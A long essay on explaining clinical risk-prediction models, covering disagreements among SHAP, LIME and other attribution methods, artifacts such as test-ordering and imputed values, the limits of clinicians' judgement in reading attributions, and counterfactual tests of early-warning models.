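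Within months, SHAP's developers replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), where they argued that both methods are sound and that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. They then computed attributions for these features and for body mass index, which the model did not use. The interventional method gave body mass index a score of zero, while the conditional method gave it some of the credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes crediting an unused feature in this way as misleading. Chen and colleagues think it can be useful, for example to detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its developers left out.

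The researchers tested the interventional and conditional methods, each on a task that suits it. In a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's top-ranked inputs to the average, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's interventional score is exactly how much the prediction changes when that input is reset to its average. In the other test, they simulated patients' drug responses using 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. They recommend the interventional method for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

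I think this mostly answers the objection that the choice is arbitrary, at least for someone who can state their question. It doesn't solve the problem of impossible patients. A clinician who sees "urea +2.4" usually can't tell which method produced it.

### Whether staff took the measurement

A doctor who orders a lactate test is often worried about the patient's circulation, so a model can learn from the fact that the test was done as well as from its result. Suppose a model adds 4 points to the risk score if the record contains any lactate result, and another 3 points for every mmol/L above 2. Compared with patients who had no test, a patient with a normal lactate of 1.5 gets "lactate +4" because the test was done. A clinician would probably read this as "the lactate is high".

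The prediction may still be good, because the doctor's worry was often justified. But if the hospital started testing lactate in every new patient, they would all get the 4 points and the model would overestimate their risk.

In some models, the problem is clear from an input's name, as with the circEWS input for how often staff measured the heart rate. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues explained models for two hospitals in Queensland in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, and such counts ranked high in both. In the model predicting children's readmission within 30 days, the number of different pathology tests came second in the SHAP ranking. In the model predicting adults' deterioration in the next eight hours, the number of recorded vital signs came fourth, ahead of the lowest oxygen saturation. Brankovic and colleagues interpret these counts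 as signs that a patient was already receiving more care.

*Improving the Performance of Outcome Prediction for Inpatients With Acute Myocardial Infarction* may contain another example.

 

In one study, a model was used to predict whether heart-attack patients would die in hospital. The input for diagnostic ultrasound had an average SHAP value of 0.279, compared with 0.188 for blood glucose. The ultrasound input appears to record only whether the scan took place, so its score would not reflect what the scan showed.

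The problem is harder to notice when the software fills in missing results. Many models can't accept a blank, so developers replace it with a typical value. *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* (Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues, 2022) used the average. A model made of decision trees could learn to recognise that exact number as a sign that nobody ordered a lactate test, but the display would still label the input "lactate".

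### The choice of method

SHAP and LIME can disagree about a model as simple as a weighted sum. In the first heart rate example, SHAP gave the earlier reading the larger score, while LIME gave the current reading the larger weight.

Brankovic and colleagues measured disagreement on their two hospital problems. They compared the inputs ranked highest by SHAP, by the weights of a logistic regression, and by deep Taylor decomposition, which passes a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs. They added up the explanations over all patients, so the results concern average rankings. They describe the agreement as generally poor to moderate. Their lists of the top five inputs overlap as follows:

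| Methods compared | Readmission: inputs in common | Deterioration: inputs in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP and regression weights | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Regression weights and deep Taylor decomposition | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

All three methods ranked the number of previous hospital stays first for readmission. For deterioration, SHAP and the regression ranked length of stay first, while deep Taylor decomposition ranked the patient's level of consciousness first.

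These numbers can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods, because at least two of the lists explain different models: the regression weights describe a regression, and deep Taylor decomposition describes a neural network. Attributions can differ sharply between models even when the method is the same, as they did for Salih and colleagues' heart-attack models. Stenwig and colleagues applied SHAP to four models of death in intensive care, all with fairly similar accuracy. For a patient with a temperature of 40.6°C, SHAP ranked the fever as the second most important reason to expect survival in two of the models, and as the most important reason to expect death in another.

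Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, made a cleaner comparison, although with images. They explained one model's classification of 56 mammograms with LIME, SHAP and RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. Any two methods shared only 20–30% of their most important pixels, and all three shared less than 10%. Two radiologists scored the explanations for ten of the images, and neither gave any explanation the top mark for agreement with their own reading. Some of the disagreement between the methods is probably due to their dividing an image into regions differently, a problem that tables of blood results don't have.

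### Tests on clinical time series

When explanation methods disagree, some of their explanations must be incomplete or wrong for a given purpose, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to rank the methods by faithfulness. Using hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, they trained three neural networks to predict each of three outcomes: death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood).

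For about 1,000 samples per task, the researchers removed the inputs that an attribution method rated important and, separately, those it rated unimportant. If the ratings are faithful, the prediction should fall a lot when the important inputs are removed and only a little when the unimportant ones are. The researchers combined the two results into one score and compared each method's score with that of random ratings.

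| Method | Better than random | Better than SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chefer's method | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | – |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the patient. Chefer's method works only for networks with attention, which weights different parts of the input. It combines those weights with slopes. KernelSHAP is the sampling-based version of SHAP and can explain any model. Fan and colleagues call LIME, DeepLIFT and GIM unreliable because each did worse than random ratings in at least two combinations. LIME used only 200 altered copies per explanation, and more might have improved its results.

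They also estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME, and they recommend against using either for deep clinical models. But that is about eight seconds per sample for KernelSHAP and under two for LIME, which is acceptable for a single alert at the bedside, though slow for reviewing all of a hospital's patients. The estimate also doesn't apply to models made of decision trees, such as P-WIN, because much faster versions of SHAP exist for them.

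*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* examined whether explanations stay stable from one moment to the next. It applied 14 explanation methods to a network that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes from 231 inputs. With SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several related methods, the attributions changed considerably between two predictions five minutes apart, although the patient was in circulatory failure at both times. Some methods that hide or shuffle inputs also produced scores influenced by measurements taken after the moment being explained.

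The researchers favour methods that learn a mask, a set of weights that hides as much of the record as possible while keeping the prediction the same. The masks gave smoother scores, which rose as the failure approached. However, the evidence comes from two patients, and the researchers judged the maps by eye. The mask methods are also designed partly to produce smooth scores, so smooth results are expected. A patient's condition may well change slowly while the model's use of the inputs changes abruptly. If so, the smoother explanation would be less faithful to the model.

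### What attributions cannot guarantee

Some of the limits are mathematical. Kumar and colleagues show that Shapley values can be uninformative when a model multiplies its inputs. Suppose a risk score is a drug's level in the blood times a measure of kidney damage, where the two are independent and both are measured in standard deviations from the average. A patient with a drug level of 3 and kidney damage of 1 scores 3 × 1 = 3, and SHAP gives each input 1.5. Lowering the kidney measure by one unit would reduce the score to 0, while lowering the drug level by one unit would reduce it only to 2. The equal attributions don't reflect this difference. Chen and colleagues' defence doesn't cover this case, because it concerns correlated inputs.

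*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give a score of zero to an input that is relevant to a prediction and a non-zero score to one that is irrelevant. The proof does not show that such cases are common in clinical models.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up as SHAP's do. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and LIME in general does not.

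A clinician may want to know whether a model's predicted risk rises or falls as a patient's heart rate goes from 65 to 75, with everything else fixed, and may use some rule to guess the answer from the attribution. The rule has a worst success rate among all models where the risk rises, and another among all models where it falls. By the theorem, these two rates can't add up to more than 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. The proof constructs two models, one where the risk rises between 65 and 75 and one where it falls, and makes them differ outside that range so that heart rate gets the same score in both.

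The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include some values outside the range in question, and the class of models must include functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks do. Decision trees produce steps instead of slopes, so they don't strictly meet the second condition, but Rules A and B above show that different step-like models can have the same attributions too. For a model known to be linear, the theorem doesn't apply and SHAP gives the right answer.

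The result concerns worst-case guarantees, so it leaves open whether SHAP does better on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five standard tables of data and three sets of images, none of them clinical. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, although LIME had done poorly in Fan and colleagues' tests. Bilodeau and colleagues changed one input slightly, while Fan and colleagues removed many inputs at once.

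Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering questions like these more directly, by changing the input many times and seeing how the model's output changes. For a model with ten inputs whose output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

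## What can medical knowledge settle, and what can it not?

Clinicians can use medical knowledge to judge whether a pattern makes physiological sense and whether it applies to their patient. They can't use it to determine which pattern the model used, because two programs with the same display can use different patterns. A clinician who picks the more sensible of two interpretations may therefore be wrong about the model even if the medical reasoning is correct. In two projects where doctors' knowledge did expose faults in a medical model or its data, the doctors could read the model's rules directly.

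### A fall in heart rate with a known cause

Suppose a patient's heart rate was 110 six hours ago and is 70 now. The warning system gives an alert, and its display shows "heart rate +1". The clinician knows that a nurse gave the patient a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, five hours ago, but the system has no input for this information.

This knowledge is useful. The fall is the intended effect of a treatment, so it is weaker evidence of deterioration than the same fall in an untreated patient, and the alert may well be false. But the clinician still doesn't know whether the model reacted to the fall or to the low current value. Two of the invented rules from earlier fit the display equally well. Rule A gives an alert when the heart rate has fallen by at least 30, and another rule, here called Rule C, gives one when the current rate is at most 75. Bayes' rule shows how far the news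 about the drug should shift the odds between them:

odds of A against C after the news = odds before × P(drug | A, readings, alert) / P(drug | C, readings, alert)

Both rules give an alert for these readings with or without the drug. The two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change.

This may not matter for the immediate decision, since the drug explains both the low value and the fall. It matters six hours later if the heart rate has settled at 70. Under Rule A the alert stops, because the heart rate has not fallen further. Under Rule C it continues for as long as the drug works. A clinician who had decided that the model reacts to falls in heart rate might take the continuing alert to mean a new problem and order tests. A more suspicious clinician might realise that the first interpretation was wrong, but they would have learned this by watching the model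 in a second situation, which takes no medical training.

Many real models, including P-WIN, have inputs for drugs. The clinician must then work out whether the predicted risk already accounts for the beta-blocker. If it does, a clinician who discounts the alert because of the drug counts its effect twice.

*To explain or not to explain?* also warns against treating an association in an explanation as a cause. Someone who sees "heart rate +1" beside a low reading might withhold the next dose to raise the heart rate and so lower the risk. The model's output would go down under either rule, but the patient, whose heart was racing before the drug, could get worse.

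### Why the plausible interpretation is tempting

Physiology provides some evidence about what a model has learned. If heart rates fall before patients deteriorate, a model trained on thousands of patients could have learned this, so a clinician can reasonably start by thinking the model is more likely to be responding to the fall than to a low value. It is hard to say how much more likely, because low values and recent falls often occur in the same patients, and a model can predict almost as well from either. A model can also learn to use anything else that predicts the outcome, including traces of treatment, testing and record-keeping that have little to do with physiology.

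The larger danger is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it agrees with what one already believes. A clinician sees "heart rate" at the top of the list, thinks of a falling heart rate, and concludes that the model is sensible because this interpretation makes sense, even though the clinician supplied it.

Suppose a committee reviews 100 models whose explanations all list heart rate as important. In 80 of them, the model uses heart rate in a medically sound way, and in the other 20 it uses heart rate as a stand-in for something irrelevant. If the reviewers assume the medically sound use every time, they approve all 100, and 80% of the approved models are sound, the same share as before the review. So this kind of review can catch a model that relies on an obviously strange feature, such as the priest's visit, but tends to miss one that misuses a medically plausible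 feature.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found a similar tendency in a user study with doctors and computer science students. The students' trust in a model was associated with how faithful its explanations were. The doctors' trust was associated with how well the explanations agreed with prior medical knowledge, and they tended to judge this agreement without first checking faithfulness. The paper suggests that the cause is a cognitive bias that comes with expertise, since students without medical knowledge could judge explanations only by their faithfulness. This is a hypothesis, and the two groups differ in more than medical knowledge. The result is still a problem for the proposal to resolve ambiguous explanations with clinicians' knowledge, because the doctors, who had the most medical knowledge, relied on plausibility.

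### The "false hope" critique and a reply to it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a well-known case against explaining single predictions in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They accept that explanations can help people see how a model behaves in general, but argue that users often can't tell whether an explanation for one patient is sensible and fall back on intuition. The explanation also adds a source of error, since it can be wrong even when the prediction is right. They would rather hospitals relied on thorough validation of a model in many different groups of patients.

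Ghassemi had taken a similar position in a September 2020 talk, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarizes. In her view, explanations should be used to audit models for flaws and biases. Doctors who use a model need to know when it is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population.

Much of this debate concerned images, where an explanation is usually a heat map laid over the picture. Abgrall and colleagues repeat a common complaint that these maps show which parts of an image influenced a prediction but not what the model detected there. In one example, a classifier's maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph are almost identical. Both highlight the dog's snout and paw, which would seem reassuring to someone who saw only the husky map.

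Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, replied that critics had generalized a problem with images to all data. A single pixel means nothing, so the viewer has to find a meaning in a pattern of pixels and may find one that the model doesn't use, whereas an entry in a health record already has a meaning. If an explanation names systolic blood pressure as the most important factor, they write, "there is no ambiguity", because the score belongs to a measurement that any trained user understands.

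There is a semantic match when an explanation refers to what a person thinks it refers to. Low-level features, which are single inputs, have this match from the start if their meaning is fixed. High-level features, which are patterns across several inputs, do not, even in health records, so someone has to check over many cases whether the person's interpretation holds.

The reply establishes which input the score belongs to. Cinà and colleagues say they make no claim about how the method calculates the score or whether its size is sensible. But a clinician usually wants to know what about the blood pressure raised the risk, and they can't learn this from the input's name, even when its meaning is fixed. The earlier baseline and lactate test examples each involved a single input with a clear name.

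Cinà and colleagues also describe how a clinician might use such a score to ask whether the predicted risk is reasonable given the importance of blood pressure. The clinician may answer no on learning that the blood pressure value is a by-product of medication. This is the beta-blocker case with a different measurement. The clinician's judgement about the patient is sound, but it would be equally sound if the model had used blood pressure in some other way.

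By their definition, a fall in heart rate is a high-level feature because it is a pattern across two readings. Their example of such a feature is a combination of two kidney measurements that indicates a stage of kidney damage. So "the model is reacting to the fall" is the kind of interpretation they think needs checking. They acknowledge this near the end of the paper, where they place time series between images and ordinary records. They say that the single values may have a defined meaning, but how they change over time is harder to grasp, so users should be cautious. They mention this only briefly, although it applies to intensive-care systems such as circEWS that use a measurement's history. They add that even a semantic match is of little use if the explanation isn't faithful to the model.

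Cinà, Röber and colleagues, from the same group, respond to Ghassemi's objection in a later paper, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). They repeat that a clinician who sees body mass index and glucose singled out may have enough information to judge whether the output is sensible. They accept that users are prone to confirmation bias but recommend training them, and point out that nobody abandons significance tests because researchers misread p-values.

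The comparison with p-values is limited. A researcher who learns the definition of a p-value can read the number correctly. Training can teach a clinician that "heart rate +1" is ambiguous, but even a perfectly trained clinician can't infer Rule A or Rule C from it, because the display doesn't contain that information. The paper is more convincing when it suggests that clinicians who check the reasons for single predictions may notice something odd and report it so that others can investigate the whole model, because a report requires only a well-founded suspicion.

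### Whether experts are specially placed to understand a model

Some recent work in philosophy and neighbouring fields gives domain experts a special role. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, defend transparency for the sake of medical practitioners, arguing that doctors who understand how a model arrives at a recommendation can engage with it critically and improve their own practice. That benefit depends on the doctors knowing the model's actual reasons, because a doctor who misinterprets an attribution is engaging with their own guess instead.

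*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Computer scientists typically ask how a model turns inputs into outputs, while experts in a scientific field often ask how the outputs fit the real world. On this division, a cardiologist is well placed to say whether a falling heart rate is a warning sign, but whether the model used the fall is a question about how the model works. The paper describes the two kinds of understanding as reciprocal, and cites the view that understanding how the model works is often a prerequisite for a meaningful explanation. This supports finding out what the model does before asking a clinician whether it makes sense.

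*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes a stronger claim for experts, calling trusted domain experts a "uniquely critical reality check" on the output of interpretation methods. They know the context and are responsible for making sure that an AI system doesn't corrupt the purpose of their work. The paper quotes Plato's *Republic*, where the flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes respond well, because the user of a thing knows most about it by experience.

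Plato's flute-player gets that knowledge from playing the flutes. Clinicians' experience is mostly with patients, and they gain experience with a particular model only after seeing many of its alerts and what followed them. This would take a while with P-WIN, where few alerts preceded an event. The paper does call for two things that would help, independent experts and methods that present their output in the field's own terms so that experts can review it efficiently.

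In *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, Wong observes that domain experts have largely avoided explanations of machine learning. He attributes this partly to the fact that their exact interpretation is often unclear. He proposes developing explanations with a mathematically guaranteed meaning and measuring how well explanations agree with expert knowledge, though such agreement by itself measures only plausibility. *Put it to the Test* (2025) argues from the philosophy of science that the output of explanation methods can give genuine understanding when researchers embed it in their work and make it testable. By that standard, a clinical interpretation such as "the model is reacting to the fall" is a hypothesis to test, and clinicians' expertise is a good source of such hypotheses.

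### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.) A less accurate program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

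*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account, reports that nobody needed a medical background to question this rule. The team asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care, and the treatment had worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' death rate low.

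The doctors explained the rule and showed why it was dangerous. They could do so because they knew how hospitals treat asthma and could read the full rule, including its direction. The neural networks provided no readable rules. The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, which the team could have corrected, but it had no way to find out what else they had learned. For example, they might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment. The team therefore used logistic regression, in which anyone could see and change the weight for asthma.

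A ranking of inputs by importance might well have hidden the problem. It would have listed "asthma" without showing whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, and doctors who think of asthma as a serious risk factor would have had good reason to approve. Jia and colleagues propose that clinicians approve such rankings, but they would have needed a further check to catch this problem. A SHAP score for one patient with asthma would probably have done better. Because asthma was a yes-or-no input, there was no trend to confuse with a level, and a negative score would have looked as strange as the rule did.

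Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its risk score is a sum of contributions read from graphs, one for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest (an average of many decision trees). The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they would investigate before removing or redrawing the graphs.

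The graph for heart rate was odd in a different way. Risk was high at very low and very high heart rates, but seemed to be the same at every rate from 40 to 120. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. For 91% of patients the record contained a zero, which meant staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal. A clinician who saw a small score for "heart rate" would naturally have assumed that the patient's pulse had been measured and was healthy.

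Whether a pattern is a fault also depends on what the model is for. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know which patients will die given the care they usually receive, and the asthma pattern is correct for that purpose. People with clinical knowledge are well suited to judge whether a pattern is a fault for a given use, once they know what the pattern is.

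### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of review into a procedure in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*. They trained a model to predict deaths in hospital using 17 inputs from the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients. The model consisted of 126 weighted rules. Each rule defined a group of patients by three to five conditions, such as being over 75 with a systolic blood pressure below 80 and a score below 10 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures responsiveness.

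Fifteen clinicians saw the ranges that defined each group, next to the ranges for all patients. They rated the group's risk of death on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase", without seeing how many patients in the group had died. The task took 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the groups by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate, and examined the rules for the groups whose two ranks differed most.

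In general, the groups that clinicians rated as riskier had higher death rates. Some of the exceptions revealed problems in the data. The clinicians expected patients with very low coma scores to be at high risk, but the death rate in certain groups was lower than they expected. The database listed intubated patients (those with a breathing tube) with the lowest possible score because staff couldn't assess their responses. Among patients with a score below 8 and no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of the intubated patients.

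Another exception involved the ratio of the oxygen in a patient's blood to the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a sign of healthy lungs, so the clinicians expected a low risk, but the death rate was higher than they expected. For 54% of patients the ratio was missing, and the researchers had filled in the average, 332.6. Two of the rules had cut-offs slightly above this number, so they mostly selected patients whose ratio had been measured, and about 60% of those patients had a breathing tube. Among patients above one of the cut-offs, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one. The clinicians were right about what a high ratio means for the lungs, but the rules reflected which patients had a breathing tube.

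Gennatas and colleagues also ranked the inputs by importance in two models, a random forest that predicted deaths and a model of the clinicians' answers. The oxygen ratio came first in both. They conclude that the reasons were very different, since the random forest used the ratio as a sign of intubation and the clinicians used it as a sign of how well the lungs worked. Someone who compared only the rankings would have seen the same input at the top of both and would probably have been reassured.

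The clinicians were sometimes wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea and high bilirubin (a waste product that the liver removes). A disagreement therefore shows that something needs checking, but not whether the data or the clinicians are wrong. To find out, the researchers wrote to the database's maintainers and obtained a newer version from which they could extract intubation status.

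They also removed the rules where clinicians' judgments differed most from the data. This made predictions worse for patients from the same dataset but better on a recoded version of the data and for patients treated in later years. That suggests the clinicians' knowledge was more durable than some of the patterns in the records. However, a model with only the 53 rules where judgments and data matched most closely did worse again, and all the data came from one hospital.

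Two features of this design protect against confirmation bias. The clinicians gave their estimates before they could know the answer, so they couldn't adjust their reasoning to fit it. Each rule also stated its inputs and ranges, which left much less to interpret than a score labelled "heart rate". The clinicians could therefore see which patients a rule picks out, but they judged those patients, not the weight that the model gives to the rule.

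In both projects, a doctor guessing the pattern from medical knowledge alone would probably have guessed wrong. The natural guesses are that asthma raises the predicted risk and that the oxygen ratio stands for healthy lungs.

The rules of a large model are hard to show in this way. Gennatas and colleagues started with about 2,000 candidate rules. They think having clinicians rate all of them might have given better results, but this would take far more of the clinicians' time. Caruana and colleagues also built a readable model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 graphs, and for that model they went back to showing the few inputs that contributed most for each patient.

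### Which questions clinical knowledge can answer

| Question | Clinical knowledge | What else is needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a falling heart rate a plausible warning sign? | Answers it | Nothing about the model |
| Does a drug explain this patient's fall in heart rate? | Usually answers it | The patient's drug chart |
| Would a known rule be dangerous if it decided who goes home? | Answers it | A statement of the rule |
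| Is this alert false? | Helps | The patient's later course |
| Why do patients with asthma die less often in the data? | Helps | Records of their treatment |
| When clinicians and a rule disagree, which is wrong? | Helps | Further data |
| Did the model react to the fall or to the low value? | Cannot answer it | The model's rules, or tests on the model |
| Does the predicted risk already allow for the beta-blocker? | Cannot answer it | The list of inputs, and tests on the model |

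## How can a clinician's interpretation be tested on the model?

If a model is reacting to a fall in heart rate, it should behave in predictable ways with other patients, so a developer can test this interpretation. The most direct method is a counterfactual test, in which the developer changes only the heart rate in a patient's record and sees how the model's output changes. The developer can also check whether the attributions for many real patients' predictions follow the pattern that the interpretation implies.

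### Changing the heart rate and rerunning the model

Three of the invented rules fit the display "heart rate +1" for the patient whose heart rate fell from 110 to 70: Rule A (a fall of at least 30), Rule B (at least 100 earlier and at most 75 now) and Rule C (at most 75 now). Made-up patients can tell the rules apart:

| Heart rate earlier, now | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
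| 98, 66 | Alert (fall of 32) | No alert (98 is under 100) | Alert |
| 100, 75 | No alert (fall of 25) | Alert | Alert |
| 70, 70 | No alert | No alert | Alert |

The first two patients are enough to identify the rule. The third is probably the test most people would think of first, because it keeps the current heart rate and removes the fall, but it gives the same result under Rules A and B. A developer therefore needs to know the competing interpretations before choosing a test.

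Clinicians can help by suggesting competing interpretations. A cardiologist might ask whether the model measures the fall in beats or as a percentage. A rule that gives an alert for a fall of at least 30% would agree with Rule A on all three patients in the table. The two rules would disagree about a patient who goes from 130 to 95, which is a fall of 35 beats but only 27%. Passing every test therefore only shows that an interpretation fits the model better than the alternatives somebody thought to try.

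When the model's output is a score, the test also measures how much the fall contributes to it. In the earlier weighted sum, replacing the patient's history with a steady 70 lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.15 above the baseline, so most of the 0.95 came from the fall. The developer has to report the replacement history with the result, because a steady 110 would give a different result.

The developer can run this test on any model, including one with no input called "trend".

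Testing real models takes more care because many inputs can come from the same readings, as in circEWS. Editing only one of these inputs makes the record inconsistent. Editing the original readings and recomputing all the inputs is safer.

### Software that looks for the smallest change

Most research on counterfactuals automates the choice of edit. The software looks for a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) give the standard form in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*. Given a record x and a model f, the software finds the record x′ closest to x, by some measure of distance, for which f(x′) differs from f(x).

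This search may not resolve the ambiguity. For the patient whose heart rate went from 110 to 70, one of the smallest changes that cancels the alert is to raise the current heart rate to 81 under Rule A, or to 76 under Rule B. Either way, the clinician learns that a slightly higher current heart rate would have prevented the alert, which is true whether the model uses the trend or the level.

A review of these methods, *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), has a similar example, in which a model classifies a patient's heart rate series as "at risk" and a slight reduction of one spike would have made the prediction normal. A smaller spike has both a lower peak and a gentler rise, so the explanation doesn't show which of them mattered. (The review comes with an open-source library of many such methods, which makes them easier for developers to try.)

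CoMTE, a widely cited method, generates counterfactuals by replacing the whole history of one or more measurements with that of another case. Replacing the heart rate history usually changes both its level and its trend. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* used CoMTE's counterfactuals in a user study with synthetic patients.

Chukwu and colleagues tested CoMTE and three other methods on 100 cases from each of four datasets, three of which contained heart tracings. Some of the counterfactuals were invalid, meaning that they did not change the prediction. On one set of heart tracings, 40 of the 100 counterfactuals from a method called AB-CF were invalid, as were 10 of the 100 from CoMTE. When the researchers added random noise to the valid counterfactuals, the model's predictions were highly sensitive to it. This is not very surprising, because the smallest change that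 alters a prediction tends to end up just past the model's threshold, where a little noise can reverse the prediction.

Hand-picked test patients can have the same weakness. The patient who goes from 100 to 75 sits exactly on both of Rule B's cut-offs, so an error of one beat could cancel the alert. A patient who goes from 102 to 74 is a slightly safer test, but only 15 pairs of whole-number readings set off Rule B without also setting off Rule A, which leaves little room to move further from the cut-offs. A developer would do better to try many pairs and see where the output changes.

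### Edited patients who could not exist

The main risk of a counterfactual test is that the edited record may be physiologically impossible, or at least unlike anything in the model's training data. Suppose the patient's record shows a temperature of 40°C six hours ago, and the developer changes the heart rate to a steady 70. Fever usually speeds up the heart, so this is a slow pulse for someone with a high fever. The model's output may then be close to arbitrary, as with the impossible patients in SHAP's calculations.

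Chukwu and colleagues object that existing methods don't account for how a change at one time affects later values. In their example, an app advises a person with diabetes to eat less carbohydrate, which would also change that person's later glucose readings. They suggest changing one point in the series, modelling the effect on the rest, and then checking the prediction.

This is good advice for someone who wants to know what would happen to the patient. But a developer who wants to know what the model responds to can't tell which change altered the output if the blood pressure and temperature change along with the heart rate. Changing the heart rate alone shows its effect more clearly, but a realistic edit is less likely to produce an input unlike the model's training data.

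The developer could avoid made-up records by comparing two groups of real patients. Both groups would have a current heart rate of about 70 and similar other values, but heart rate would have fallen by 30 or more in one group and been steady in the other. The developer would then compare the model's outputs for the two groups. But patients whose heart rate has just fallen may differ in other ways. For example, more of them may have received a beta-blocker, and the model's output may depend on that. There may also be few patients to compare, particularly for a case as narrow as Rule B without Rule A.

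Other methods use real data to guide the search. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) describes retrieving an existing case from the other class, on the grounds that historical examples are inherently plausible. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) edits the original series but pulls it towards real examples, using a distance measure that allows for differences in timing. *EvoMorph* (2026), which explains models that use pulse signals from a light sensor, requires the edited signal to fit the data distribution and keep the character of the original.

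A generative model could also produce a new history that fits the rest of the record. *EHR2Path* (2025) describes a model that simulates how a patient's measurements, including heart rate, temperature and blood pressure, will develop over 24 hours. In the examples shown, the simulated values remain coherent and clinically plausible. However, the simulated kidney results are sometimes smoother than the real ones and underestimate sharp changes. A generator that did the same to heart rates would be a poor tool for testing how a warning system responds to a sudden fall.

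### Tests on intensive-care models

Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, ran many tests of this kind on models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care records. They edited the records of survivors with healthy vital signs to simulate sick patients. In some tests they kept one vital sign around a chosen value for all 48 hours to see how the models responded to that level. They also made 12 records in which one or three vital signs got steadily worse, and two doctors confirmed that all 12 should receive a high predicted risk.

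The models detected 44% of the worsening cases on average:

| Model | Detected, one vital sign worsening | Detected, three vital signs worsening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 2 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 5 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 4 of 9 | 0 of 3 |

The level tests revealed faults that a list of important inputs would not show. Logistic regression responded to dangerous values at only one end of each vital sign's range, so it might react to a very high value but not to a very low one. The LSTM hardly reacted to abnormal glucose, even though glucose ranked high among its important inputs. A clinician who saw glucose near the top of the ranking would probably have assumed that the model could detect dangerously low blood sugar.

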